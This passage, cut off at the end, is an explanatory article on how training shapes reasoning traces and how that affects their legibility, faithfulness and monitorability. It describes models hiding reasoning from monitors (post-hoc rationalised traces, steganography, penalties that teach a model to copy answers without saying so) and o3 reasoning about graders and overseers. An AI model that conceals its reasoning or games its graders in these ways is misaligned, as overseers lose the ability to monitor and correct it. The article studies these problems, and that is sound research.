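# Constraints on the form of reasoning traces in training, and their effect on legibility

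## What is a reasoning trace, and how can training constrain its form?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought (CoT), before it answers. On a hard problem, the trace can run to many pages. Developers build reasoning models because the working improves answers in mathematics, programming and science. They also search the trace for mistakes and signs of misbehaviour, automated monitors scan it, and users usually see some version of it. A form constraint is any training pressure on the trace's language, style, layout or length, whatever the trace is about.

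### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far, picks one, appends it, and repeats the process with the longer sequence. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are networks with a fixed number of layers in which every position can use information from earlier positions. For example, once the model has written "17 × 20 = 340", it can use the 340 in a later step instead of computing it again.

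Written steps matter because a transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many computations it can do in sequence before it emits a token. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that writing T steps raises this limit to T, so a transformer of constant depth can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with T gates can solve. In the paper's experiments, small transformers learned tasks that probably have no parallel shortcut, such as composing permutations and repeated squaring, with only a few layers when they wrote out steps. Without written steps, they needed a very large number of layers or failed.

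Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that on sufficiently hard tasks a transformer has to use its trace as working memory, because the trace is the only route by which the result of a late layer can get back to an early one. This argument does not require the memory to be in English, or in any language a person knows. Korbak and colleagues expect the trace to stay mostly readable because models learn a strong habit of ordinary language from the human text they first train on.

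### Why an outcome reward leaves the form open

Training on human text teaches a model to predict what comes next. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this training on questions that a developer has collected with good traces and answers, making those traces and answers more probable. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes several attempts at a question without an example to copy, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

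With an outcome reward, the score depends only on whether the final answer is right. A program checks this by comparing a number with the reference solution or running the model's code against tests. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of how developers train AI agents, attributes the popularity of this reward to its low cost, since nobody has to annotate the intermediate steps.

The arithmetic of one common method, the one behind *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), makes the consequence for the trace plain. The model writes a group of attempts at the same question, and attempt i, with reward r_i, receives an "advantage":

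A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then applies that number to the whole attempt, including the trace. If one right attempt is in tidy English and another switches between English and Chinese in half-sentences, both get +1.73, because the reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

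Under such a reward, therefore, only indirect influences keep the text near ordinary language. The model has habits from earlier training, and many recipes add a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. The French company Mistral dropped this penalty when training the models in *Magistral* (2025), on the grounds that the model drifts a long way regardless and that keeping the reference copy uses computing power.

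### Where a developer can act on the form

Developers can first constrain the form of traces through the examples the model imitates before RL begins, in a round of SFT called a cold start. RL then works on the habits the model already has, so the starting style can last. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured whether a second model could recover the answer from the trace alone, without seeing the question. Across 40 tasks, the scores before and after RL had a correlation of 0.62, so traces that were clear before RL tended to remain clear.

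Those examples often come from earlier models, so developers can also filter them before training. For *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral removed traces with poor formatting, heavy repetition or unwanted switches of language. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes repairing some traces as well. From about 35 million reasoning examples, simple cleaning rules kept 34.7 million, and stronger "teacher" models rebuilt the reasoning for another 201,000 that had good questions but poor traces. Filtering affects the next model trained on the traces without changing the model that wrote them.

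During RL itself, a developer can add a term to the reward:

R = R_answer + λ·R_form

Here R_answer is the outcome reward, R_form scores how the trace reads (say, the share of its words in the right language), and λ sets the weight of form relative to correctness. At λ = 0, only the answer affects the reward. If both scores run from 0 to 1, the expected reward is p + λf, where p is the chance of a right answer and f is the average form score. At λ = 0.1, maximising this reward can mean losing up to 10 percentage points of accuracy to raise the average form score from 0 to 1. At any λ below 1, a right answer with a form score of 0 still earns more than a wrong answer with a form score of 1.

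In Magistral's training, a response with the required layout earns a reward of 0.1, and one without it earns nothing and gets no further grading. A right answer adds 0.9, and keeping the question, trace and answer in one language adds 0.1. So a response in the required layout earns 1.0 if the answer is right but the trace mixes languages, and 0.2 if the answer is wrong but the question, trace and answer are all in the same language.

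Even a small λ can push the model strongly towards the preferred form. When a question is so easy that every attempt in the group is right, the rewards differ only through λ·R_form. If the method then divides by the group's standard deviation, λ cancels out, so the push is at full strength however small λ is. Magistral's recipe normalises over a larger batch, which should mostly avoid this. Some developers want form to be nearly mandatory. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), during the stage that trains on human preferences, a response to an English prompt scores 10 points below the lowest score in the batch if it contains any non-English tokens, including in the trace.

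Length penalties are a common special case of R_form and have several variants. In the standard version, given in *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), a right answer receives a reward of 1 − γ × length and a wrong one receives 0, with γ kept small so that brevity does not dominate the reward. Magistral's penalty starts only as a response nears the maximum length and never exceeds 0.1. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) penalises only responses that exceed a length threshold set for each problem, and the penalty is larger on problems the model reliably solves. This penalty is switched off in alternate phases of training.

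The remaining option, which requires no training of the reasoning model, is to leave the raw trace as it is and have a second model rewrite it for display. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish the raw trace, the provider's summary and the explanation on a user's screen, because each rewrite can lose hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and add coherence the original lacked. For many leading models, outsiders get only the summary. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, left GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of their comparison for that reason.

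### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

People use "readable", "honest" and "transparent" almost interchangeably to describe traces, which causes much confusion. An invented example helps distinguish these properties. A model is asked three times how many jars 17 boxes hold if each box holds 24, and it answers 408 each time. On one of these occasions, someone has left an answer key in the prompt by mistake.

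| Trace | What the model writes | What actually produces 408 |
|---|---|---|
| Worked | 17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 68. 340 + 68 = 408. | The two products and their sum |
| Copied | 17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 68. 340 + 68 = 408. | The answer key in the prompt |
| Shorthand | score 34~ quad 六八 knit knit ok | The two products, in a notation of the model's own |

Legibility is how well a given reader, human or machine, can follow the trace. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) grades it from 0 (gibberish, or a different language from the prompt) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). A language model assigns the grade by judging how well the person who asked the question could follow the trace. The worked and copied traces would both get a 4, and the shorthand perhaps a 0 or 1. The grade doesn't measure whether the reasoning is correct or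 whether the model used it.

That definition specifies "a given reader" because a trace can be legible to one reader and not to another. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 99.7% on this legibility scale. Roytburg and colleagues instead measured how well much weaker models could finish a problem when given part of another model's trace. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models they studied, but it ranked 11th on that test. Some of the gap arises because more thorough traces also score higher on the second measure, but a trace that is clear to a person can evidently skip steps that a small model needs.

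Faithfulness is how far the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. The worked and copied traces are identical word for word, so reading them can't show which is faithful, but editing them can. Changing 68 to 78 in the worked trace changes the model's answer to 418. The same edit to the copied trace leaves the answer at 408, while a change to the key does alter it. The shorthand is ugly but also faithful, because the model starts getting the sum wrong when the shorthand is deleted.

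*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three forms of unfaithfulness. One is post-hoc rationalisation, and the copied trace is an example of it. In another, the model needs the extra tokens for its computation, but their text does not reflect that computation. In the third, steganography, the model hides content it uses in its reasoning inside innocent-looking wording.

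In practice, a reasoning trace can have little influence on the model's answer. Yu and colleagues cut traces short at every token and checked whether the answer was already settled. After outcome-reward training of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, the trace's influence on the answer had fallen on 19 of 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended close to zero. These were small models on puzzle-like tasks, many of which they could learn without any written reasoning, so the figures probably overstate the problem for harder tasks.

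OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour from what it can observe. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor and the question as well as on the model. A monitor that sees only the worked and copied traces can't tell whether the model copied the key, even though those traces are legible. If a monitor has learned the shorthand notation, however, it might easily tell from the shorthand trace whether the model split 24 into 20 and 4.

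Li, Ma and colleagues found that monitoring and faithfulness can diverge in real models. In one study, a jury of three OpenAI models graded security analyses by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The jury saw the code, the trace, the final answer and the reference answer, but gave exactly the right grade only 42% of the time. Always guessing the most common grade would have scored 53%. In a second study, a monitor correctly identified the cases where a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer, but a rule that used only the final answer did equally well. Seven separate analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

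### Pressure on form and pressure on content

Training can constrain the form of a reasoning trace, for example by requiring English, or put pressure on its content, for example by discouraging the model from stating a particular intention. Either can be added to the reward as a term. Korbak and colleagues list both together as kinds of direct supervision, with examples that include making the trace shorter, holding it to a style, and keeping offensive material out.

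They differ in how the model can satisfy them. A reward for English could turn the shorthand trace into the worked one without changing the underlying computation. Suppose instead that the copied trace had begun "the key has 408, so use that", and the developer penalises any mention of the key. The model can avoid the penalty either by not copying or by copying without mentioning the key. A reward that scores only the text gives both the same score, but the second makes the copying harder for a monitor to detect than it was before the penalty.

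Training recipes differ in whether they limit deliberate pressure on the trace to its form. Nemotron-Cascade's language penalty covers the trace, but the model that scores responses for human preference is normally given only the final summary, so the deliberate pressure on the trace is on its form. DeepSeek-R1's developers also excluded the trace from their helpfulness score, but they applied their harmlessness score to the entire response, including the reasoning, which put pressure on the trace's content.

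The distinction between form and content is less clear for length limits. A token limit doesn't target any topic, but the model has to leave something out to meet it, and Korbak and colleagues warn that a length penalty might lead a model to skip important steps. Style constraints can have the same problem. A grader that rewards confident prose could train a model to drop remarks like "wait, is that right?", which may be very useful to a monitor.

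### The developer's choice

A developer has to decide whether to constrain the form of the raw trace, and how strongly. It can leave the form alone, set a style at the cold start and then stop, include a term for form in the reward throughout training, or tidy only the displayed version. Readable traces are easier for people to check and for later models to learn from, and shorter ones cost less to produce. But a constraint may reduce accuracy, and it may produce text that reads well but reveals less of the model's reasoning.

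The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI developers, recommends that developers, all else equal, prefer not to train traces to "look nice". It allows that process supervision, meaning training on the reasoning steps themselves, might prove worth a loss of monitorability. Taken literally, the advice also covers a language reward, because it asks developers to avoid training the trace for any purpose except better outputs and actions. But the reason given is that monitoring fails once a model's written thoughts diverge from its actions, which applies much more obviously to pressure on content than to a language reward.

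## What happens to the text when only the answer is rewarded?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, comes close to a pure test of rewarding only the answer. DeepSeek applied RL without a cold start to a base model, one that has only learned to predict text. The reward gave equal weight to a right answer and to putting the reasoning between a pair of tags. It did not depend on the wording between the tags. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and the traces grew steadily longer. They were also hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese.

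DeepSeek deliberately left the form of the reasoning open because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. It kept a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, but replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, or about 25 times over 10,400 steps. The penalty could therefore slow the model's drift without keeping its writing close to ordinary text.

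It is hard to judge how bad the traces were, because DeepSeek did not report how often they mixed languages. One published excerpt, from an intermediate version of the model, is easy to follow. In it, the model breaks off with "Wait, wait. Wait." and rechecks an equation. To train R1 itself, DeepSeek added example traces and a reward for keeping to one language.

### Mixed languages

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) tried to find which training stage causes language mixing by comparing successive versions of two Chinese model families on the same mathematics problems, in English and in Chinese. Models trained with RL on checkable answers mixed languages most, followed by base models, then models that had gone through SFT and training on human preferences. Imitating tidy examples therefore seems to suppress mixing that is already present in the base model,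 and RL seems to bring it back to a higher level than before.

*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found that as RL proceeds, reasoning reverts to whichever language dominated the model's original training text, with a severe loss of accuracy in languages with little training data. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that the mix of languages in a trace mirrors the mix in the model's internal representations. This is consistent with the model falling back on the languages it processes most readily when nothing rewards it for doing otherwise. However, the second study did not follow models through training and left out R1-Zero, so it can't confirm that RL causes the mixing.

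OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens in a near-final version of the model were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words often made sense in the English sentences around them, and they were more frequent when the model's reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. OpenAI does not explain the increase.

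Mixing languages is arguably the mildest kind of illegibility. A monitor that reads both languages can follow a sensible substitution, and bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence, as Sullivan and Koller (2026) point out in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*.

### o3's vocabulary

The reasoning traces of o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, are full of ordinary English words in places where they make little sense, such as "disclaim", "illusions", "overshadow", "vantage" and "marinade". *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) compared how often such words appear in o3's traces and in web text from around 2017. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in the traces as in the web text. The odd words were more common on GPQA than in the paper's main tests, which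 were for deceptive behaviour, so they aren't a reaction to prompts about deception.

A word's meaning can also change while its frequency and grammar stay normal, which is called semantic drift. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, looked for this in versions of o3 from a stretch of RL before any safety training. They studied "metagaming", which is reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story the model has been given. They tracked the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" across five test environments. The model rarely used these words early in the RL run. Later it used them more often, and more of the uses referred to a grader or overseer outside the story.

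These words are harder to catch than "marinade". A program that counts rare words will flag "marinade", but a sentence about a scoreboard looks ordinary. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to spot them. They found a similar case in "Redwood", which apparently comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Across the five environments, the model wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", and used it loosely for things to do with deception, evaluation or alignment.

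Calling a grader a "watcher" is a small step from ordinary English, and people coin jargon of this kind all the time. Part of the increase must also reflect a change of subject. Over the same training, the share of o3 samples containing a statement that the model was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, and reasoning that discusses graders more will need more words for them. Longer traces don't explain this change of subject, because in one environment metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant.

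Other passages are much further from English. In a trace from the same period, o3 wrote "They can inspect vantage of conversation", which a reader can still roughly interpret. Sullivan and Koller quote lines from GPT-5 that METR, another testing organisation, found during its evaluation. These include "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", and it's hard to guess what they refer to. The released o3 also repeats its odd words in long runs, which seems to come mostly from its later safety training.

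### Drift without a push

The most general explanation is that wording drifts because nothing constrains it. In the earlier group of 16 attempts, the 4 right ones get +1.73 each and the rest get −0.58. Of these 16, 12 might call the program that checks the work "the tests" and 4 might call it "the watchers", where the choice of name doesn't affect the answer.

- If one of the four "watchers" attempts is right, the pushes on that word are 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding.
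- If two of the four happen to be right, the total is 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58 = +2.3. The total for "the tests" is −2.3.

In the second case, training makes "watchers" more likely purely by chance, and the model then uses the word more often in its next attempts. Chance may later make the word less likely, but nothing returns it to its old frequency, so small shifts can add up over thousands of steps. Biologists call the equivalent process in populations genetic drift.

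Meanings can shift in the same way, because the reward depends on how the model uses a word, not on how a person would read it. For example, "watchers" can refer to the grader as long as later steps in the trace treat it that way.

Sullivan and Koller put the argument into mathematical form. They define the language drift of a model π as

LD(π) = average over prompts x of KL( P(trace, answer | x) ‖ π(trace, answer | x) )

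Here P is the distribution of what people would write, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly π predicts text drawn from P. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows without limit as π gives less and less probability to text that people do write. Under an outcome reward, the expected score depends only on the total probability of a right answer, summed over all traces that lead to it. Training can therefore move probability from readable traces to unreadable ones without changing that total. Sullivan and Koller prove that an RL run whose reward never falls can reach any amount of drift. In SFT the drift is bounded, because the model has to keep fitting a fixed set of examples.

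These theorems describe what training permits, not what usually happens. Sullivan and Koller also prove a stronger theorem, that any cap on drift also caps the reward the model can reach. This does not show that good performance requires unreadable text, because their definition of drift covers the answer as well as the trace. Suppose people get a question wrong 10% of the time, and the model writes exactly the traces that people write but almost never gives a wrong answer. As its chance of a wrong answer approaches zero, its measured drift goes to infinity, even though every trace is in plain English. Sullivan and Koller would still call this drift, since the same traces now lead to different answers.

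Their experiment is more informative. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, using either RL or SFT on worked solutions, with five random seeds for each. To estimate legibility, they cut each trace at ten points and asked three other small models to guess its final answer without seeing the question. The last column below gives the difference between RL and SFT on this test. Negative numbers mean that the RL traces were harder to follow.

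| Base model | Accuracy before training | After RL | After SFT | Legibility, RL minus SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The differences barely changed when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. Their explanation is that a model's language drifts as it learns new skills. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two-thirds of its gain under RL came from learning to stop after answering instead of inventing another question. Llama and Gemma had to learn new skills, and their language changed as they did. In one Llama trace, the model confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

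Sullivan and Koller also tested whether models trained in the same way, but with different seeds, could follow one another's traces. For Llama and Gemma, the RL-trained models were worse at this than the SFT-trained ones, so each RL run seems to have drifted in its own direction. Luck would produce this pattern, whereas a search for the most efficient notation might be expected to lead different runs to similar notations.

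The evidence is limited to tiny models, traces of at most 256 tokens, and one dataset. The claim about new skills is based on a contrast between Qwen and two other models that differ from it in many ways. The legibility comparison is between RL and SFT on clear, human-written solutions, so it doesn't show that RL made the traces less legible than they were before training. Some of the gap may come from muddled arithmetic instead of changed language, since a model that is wrong 80% of the time will often write traces that don't lead clearly to any answer.

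### By-products of rewarded attempts

Another proposed mechanism is that training applies a single reward to the whole attempt. Suppose a model works on a hard problem for many pages, lapses into nonsense for a paragraph, then recovers and gets the right answer. Training then makes every token more likely, including the nonsense. Some researchers call such phrases spandrels, a term from evolutionary biology for features that survive as by-products of something useful.

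This works only if the nonsense does little harm. If it usually led to wrong answers, the penalties would outweigh the occasional lucky reward. The effect is most likely on hard problems, because a rare success is strongly reinforced. When only 1 attempt in 16 is right, the formula from DeepSeek-R1 gives that attempt an advantage of +3.87, more than twice what each right attempt gets when 4 are right. Long traces on hard problems also leave the most room for lapses.

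*CWM* (2025), Meta's report on a 32-billion-parameter open model, describes gibberish becoming rarer at the start of RL because it usually lowers the reward. Later it could increase again when some successful attempts happened to contain it, especially in long software engineering tasks. This happened even though CWM's recipe doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would have reinforced rare successes more strongly.

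Meta discarded any attempt containing a token that was among the rarest 28,000 or so in a vocabulary of 128,256 and that the model had given a probability below about one in 950,000. After that, gibberish no longer increased. This is good evidence that RL can reinforce gibberish, and it comes from a developer with no connection to o3. However, Meta doesn't say how common the gibberish was or give examples, and a filter for very improbable tokens wouldn't catch "scoreboard".

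If the by-product account is right, deleting the odd phrases and letting the model continue should leave its accuracy unchanged. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) found instead that accuracy fell considerably when the illegible parts were removed. This suggests that those parts were of some use to the models, although Jose's data has problems, discussed below. Some passages may be by-products while others are useful. A phrase repeated fourteen times in a row probably contributes nothing, but "watchers" plainly has a function in a sentence about who might check the work. A phrase might also start as an accident and become useful once the model has learned to associate it with something.

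### Shorthand

Some departures from ordinary prose save tokens. "Linter complaining" is shorter than "The linter is complaining", so under a length penalty it gets a slightly higher reward when both lead to the right answer. A hard length limit has a similar effect without an explicit penalty, because an attempt that reaches the limit before answering gets no reward. People's private notes become shortened in a similar way, and can become unreadable to anyone else.

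This explains dropped articles and clipped sentences well, but not much of what makes o3's traces strange. "Overshadow" is no shorter than the words it replaces, and repeating it wastes tokens. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read even though they were getting longer. Shorthand is also the easiest of these changes for readers to handle, at least at first, because they can usually restore the missing words. It becomes a problem when they can't recover the information those words carried.

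### Loops

Repetition may not need to be explained by reward. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found that every model it tested gets stuck repeating itself at low temperature, where a model sticks to its most probable next token. Smaller models loop more than larger ones in the same family, models trained to imitate a stronger teacher loop far more than the teacher does, and most models loop more on harder competition problems. A useful way of thinking would probably not be most common in weak copies of good models, so looping looks more like a failure to learn what to do next.

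*Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes how a loop develops. The model reaches an impasse and begins to repeat the same reasoning in different words. Then the wording starts to repeat too, and a characteristic pattern in the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text, keeps the loop going. Internal signals can predict some loops before they are visible in the text.

Outcome rewards can still reinforce loops when the model escapes from one and answers correctly, because training reinforces the whole trace. Apollo observed that GPT-5.3-Codex used more foreign words in looping states, which suggests that different kinds of degraded text tend to occur together. But researchers who see repetition as a training fault expect better training to remove it without any loss of ability, whereas removing useful shorthand would be expected to reduce ability.

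### Is drift the default?

Researchers disagree about what this implies for a developer who rewards only the answer. Some think outcome rewards normally change the meanings of words in the trace, so a model with very legible traces has probably been under some pressure to write that way, whether or not its developer has said so. Others think o3 is an outlier. In their view, an outcome reward doesn't determine whether traces are legible, and a model that writes legibly at the start of RL will generally continue to.

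The argument that traces drift by default rests on three models from unrelated developers, R1-Zero, o3 and CWM, whose traces all deteriorated to some degree under RL. For o3, Schoen and Nitishinskaya observed the change across successive versions of one model, before any safety training could have caused it. Countermeasures can easily go unnoticed. Meta described CWM's gibberish filter in one item of a list of technical adjustments, and a reader of the finished model's traces would have no reason to suspect that the filter existed. Some researchers consider it significant that the traces of Anthropic's Claude models lack even the clipped phrases that pressure on length would be expected to produce.

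Those who favour the starting-point view reply that no model outside OpenAI produces traces remotely like o3's. People who have read many traces from DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemini, Grok and Kimi models describe them as close to ordinary English, and several of these models are more capable than o3. OpenAI's models may count as only one piece of evidence, because later ones could have picked up the vocabulary by training on earlier ones' traces. Even R1-Zero's traces, which were trained with almost no constraints, seem to have been easier to read than o3's. Yu and colleagues found that clear traces tend to stay clear through RL, and Sullivan and Koller saw no drift in their Qwen runs. Both findings fit the starting-point view.

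One important piece of evidence for widespread illegibility has since proved unreliable. Jose had GPT-4o grade traces on 100 GPQA questions, with higher scores for less legible text. R1 averaged 4.3, and 29.4% of its traces scored above 7. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a 2026 research note, the blogger nostalgebraist ran the same code with a different company hosting the model. The average fell to about 2.3, and no trace scored above 5. R1's error rate also fell from 40% to 29%, and from 78% to 48% on the questions where the original traces had been least legible. The first host was probably running the model badly. Jose accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated the results and that the original paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Months later, Sullivan and Koller still cited that paper as evidence of illegible reasoning.

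The re-run tested R1, which DeepSeek had trained to be readable, so it doesn't show how legible R1-Zero was. It also provides no evidence about semantic drift, because GPT-4o would give a sentence with "scoreboard" in it a good legibility grade.

A more basic weakness of the drift-by-default view is that it can fit almost any observation. Its supporters can count illegible traces as evidence and attribute legible ones to a countermeasure by the developer, which outsiders can rarely check. R1 has been cited both ways, first as an example of illegible reasoning and then, when its traces turned out to be readable, as an example of successful countermeasures. The view makes no predictions about particular models unless its supporters specify in advance which legible model would count against it.

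The starting-point view has a similar problem. When odd text appears, its supporters can blame a poor starting point or a bug, but they have to find a new fault each time. Nobody used the view to predict that GPT-5.3-Codex would begin to mix scripts. A "good starting point" also usually comes from SFT on tidy traces, which is itself a form constraint. If legibility lasts only because a developer trained it in, the two sides may disagree less about the facts than about what to call the default.

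The evidence from Claude doesn't settle the disagreement. Anthropic has said that it stopped rewarding traces directly with the Claude 4.5 models, although these models were first trained to imitate traces from earlier Claude models. Their traces stayed readable. One side takes this as evidence that starting with readable traces protects a model during RL. The other side thinks the models inherited the effects of earlier pressure on traces through the examples they imitated, and that there was some new pressure when graders accidentally saw traces.

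Outcome rewards clearly allow the language of the trace to drift, and in at least one large model some words did take on new meanings. But widespread gibberish looks avoidable, and high ability probably doesn't require it. It is still unknown how quickly meanings shift when a model starts with readable traces and then goes through a long run of RL with no pressure on the trace.

### The experiment that would decide it

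A controlled experiment would start with copies of one capable base model. One copy would get no cold start, another would learn to imitate clear traces, and a third would learn to imitate traces with an odd vocabulary. Each would then go through the same long RL run with only an outcome reward, while a matching set of copies would also get a reward for form. The developer would need to apply no grader, filter or length penalty to the traces in the outcome-only runs, and repeat each run with several seeds.

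If the copy that starts from clear traces steadily becomes less clear under the outcome reward, but not in the matching run with a reward for form, then traces drift by default even from a clear start. If it stays clear while the copy with the odd vocabulary stays odd, the starting point determines how clear the traces are. Sullivan and Koller's experiment can't distinguish these outcomes, because they compared RL with SFT and never ran RL after SFT.

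A single legibility grade wouldn't be enough. Researchers would need to save versions of the model throughout training and have people label what selected words refer to in each version's traces, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya did for "watchers". They should also delete or paraphrase the odd passages to see whether the model depends on them. The tasks should include some that the base model can nearly do and some that it can't, since Sullivan and Koller's results suggest that the difference matters.

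Scale is the main obstacle. R1-Zero's training used 512 attempts per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, and a short run without drift would not show whether a longer one would drift. Large developers already have much of the necessary data in the saved versions of their models. They could publish random samples of traces from before, during and after RL, along with a full list of everything in training that acted on the trace.

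## What does it take to make reasoning readable, and what does it cost?

DeepSeek made R1's reasoning readable by shaping its form at almost every stage of training. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of DeepSeek's report published in *Nature*. Its unusually detailed supplement includes a test of how much performance a model loses when it is rewarded for keeping to one language.

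### Making the example traces

The raw material for the cold start was R1-Zero's own reasoning.

1. DeepSeek gathered thousands of varied reasoning questions and sampled several attempts at each from R1-Zero, at a fairly high temperature so that the attempts differed.
2. It kept only attempts with a right answer and a readable format. Simple rules removed traces that repeated themselves or mixed languages.
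3. Human annotators rewrote traces in a natural, conversational style.
4. DeepSeek gave these rewrites to a language model as examples, and the model rewrote more traces in the same style.
5. Annotators checked the model's rewrites for quality and consistency.
6. DeepSeek fine-tuned its base model on the results for two or three passes, and only then began RL.

DeepSeek also used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to clean up formatting and translate any passages in other languages into the language of the question. R1-Zero had given only a result after its reasoning, so DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 write a short solution to go with each trace and instructed it not to add steps that weren't in the trace.

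The rewriting changed the voice of the traces as well as their layout. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, whereas R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek preferred traces that start by understanding the problem and then reason in the first person, reflecting and checking along the way. R1 therefore sounds like a person thinking aloud partly because annotators wrote its examples that way.

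DeepSeek says its main motive was to improve the product, because users find reasoning more intuitive and engaging when it reads like first-person thought, and harder to follow when it mixes languages. It also warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that the vivid reasoning mostly reflects DeepSeek's own engineering and isn't a sign of human-like intelligence. The warning is a good one, because a user who reads "hmm, let me check that" will naturally assume that the model is checking something, and the style alone is no evidence that it is.

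The earlier preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, gives somewhat different reasons: readability, a more stable start to RL, and better performance from designing the examples around human ideas of good reasoning. The later supplement is more cautious about the last reason, saying that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond what those ideas allow.

DeepSeek's scores at each stage give some evidence on this. CNMO is a Chinese high school mathematics olympiad, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about how to format its answer. All figures are percentages.

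| Test | R1-Zero | After cold start | After first RL stage | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

The model in the "after cold start" column is the base model trained on a few thousand examples, with no RL, so the fall from 77.9 to 59.0 on AIME should not be read as the effect of tidying the reasoning. R1-Zero started from the same base model and scored 15.6% on AIME when its RL began, so the examples seem to have added about 43 points. DeepSeek attributes the remaining gap to the small number of examples.

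The final R1 still scored below R1-Zero on CNMO and GPQA, and DeepSeek marks both differences as statistically significant. Human-style reasoning could explain the gap, but so could either of two differences in training. R1-Zero's training used about 101,000 GPU-hours, compared with 41,000 for R1, and DeepSeek let R1-Zero write up to 65,536 tokens late in training, twice the limit in R1's first RL stage. R1 also ended up well ahead on programming and following instructions, so these results don't show that readable reasoning is worse overall.

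The examples cost little to compute. DeepSeek puts the GPU cost of creating all its fine-tuning data at about $10,000, out of $294,000 for R1-Zero and R1 together. That figure excludes the cost of annotators.

### The language consistency reward

Even after this cold start, R1's traces began to mix languages during RL, particularly when the questions came in several languages. DeepSeek responded with a language consistency reward:

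R_language = (words in the target language) ÷ (all words in the trace)

If a 1,000-word trace for an English question contains 30 Chinese words, it scores 0.97. Guo and colleagues add this score directly to the rest of the reward, so the weight λ from the earlier formula is 1. Language can therefore count for as much as correctness, and a wrong answer reasoned entirely in English gets the same reward as a right one reasoned entirely in Chinese. In practice, nearly all of a trace is already in the target language, so the language scores of different attempts differ by only a few hundredths.

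The reward depends on a proportion, so it doesn't directly favour long or short traces. It also doesn't measure meaning, so English gibberish gets full marks, and so does a sentence that uses "watchers" to mean a grader. DeepSeek also filtered traces for readability. After the first RL stage, it sampled about 600,000 correct traces for a second round of fine-tuning and threw out those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. It used the language reward again in the second RL stage.

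### How group scoring amplifies small differences

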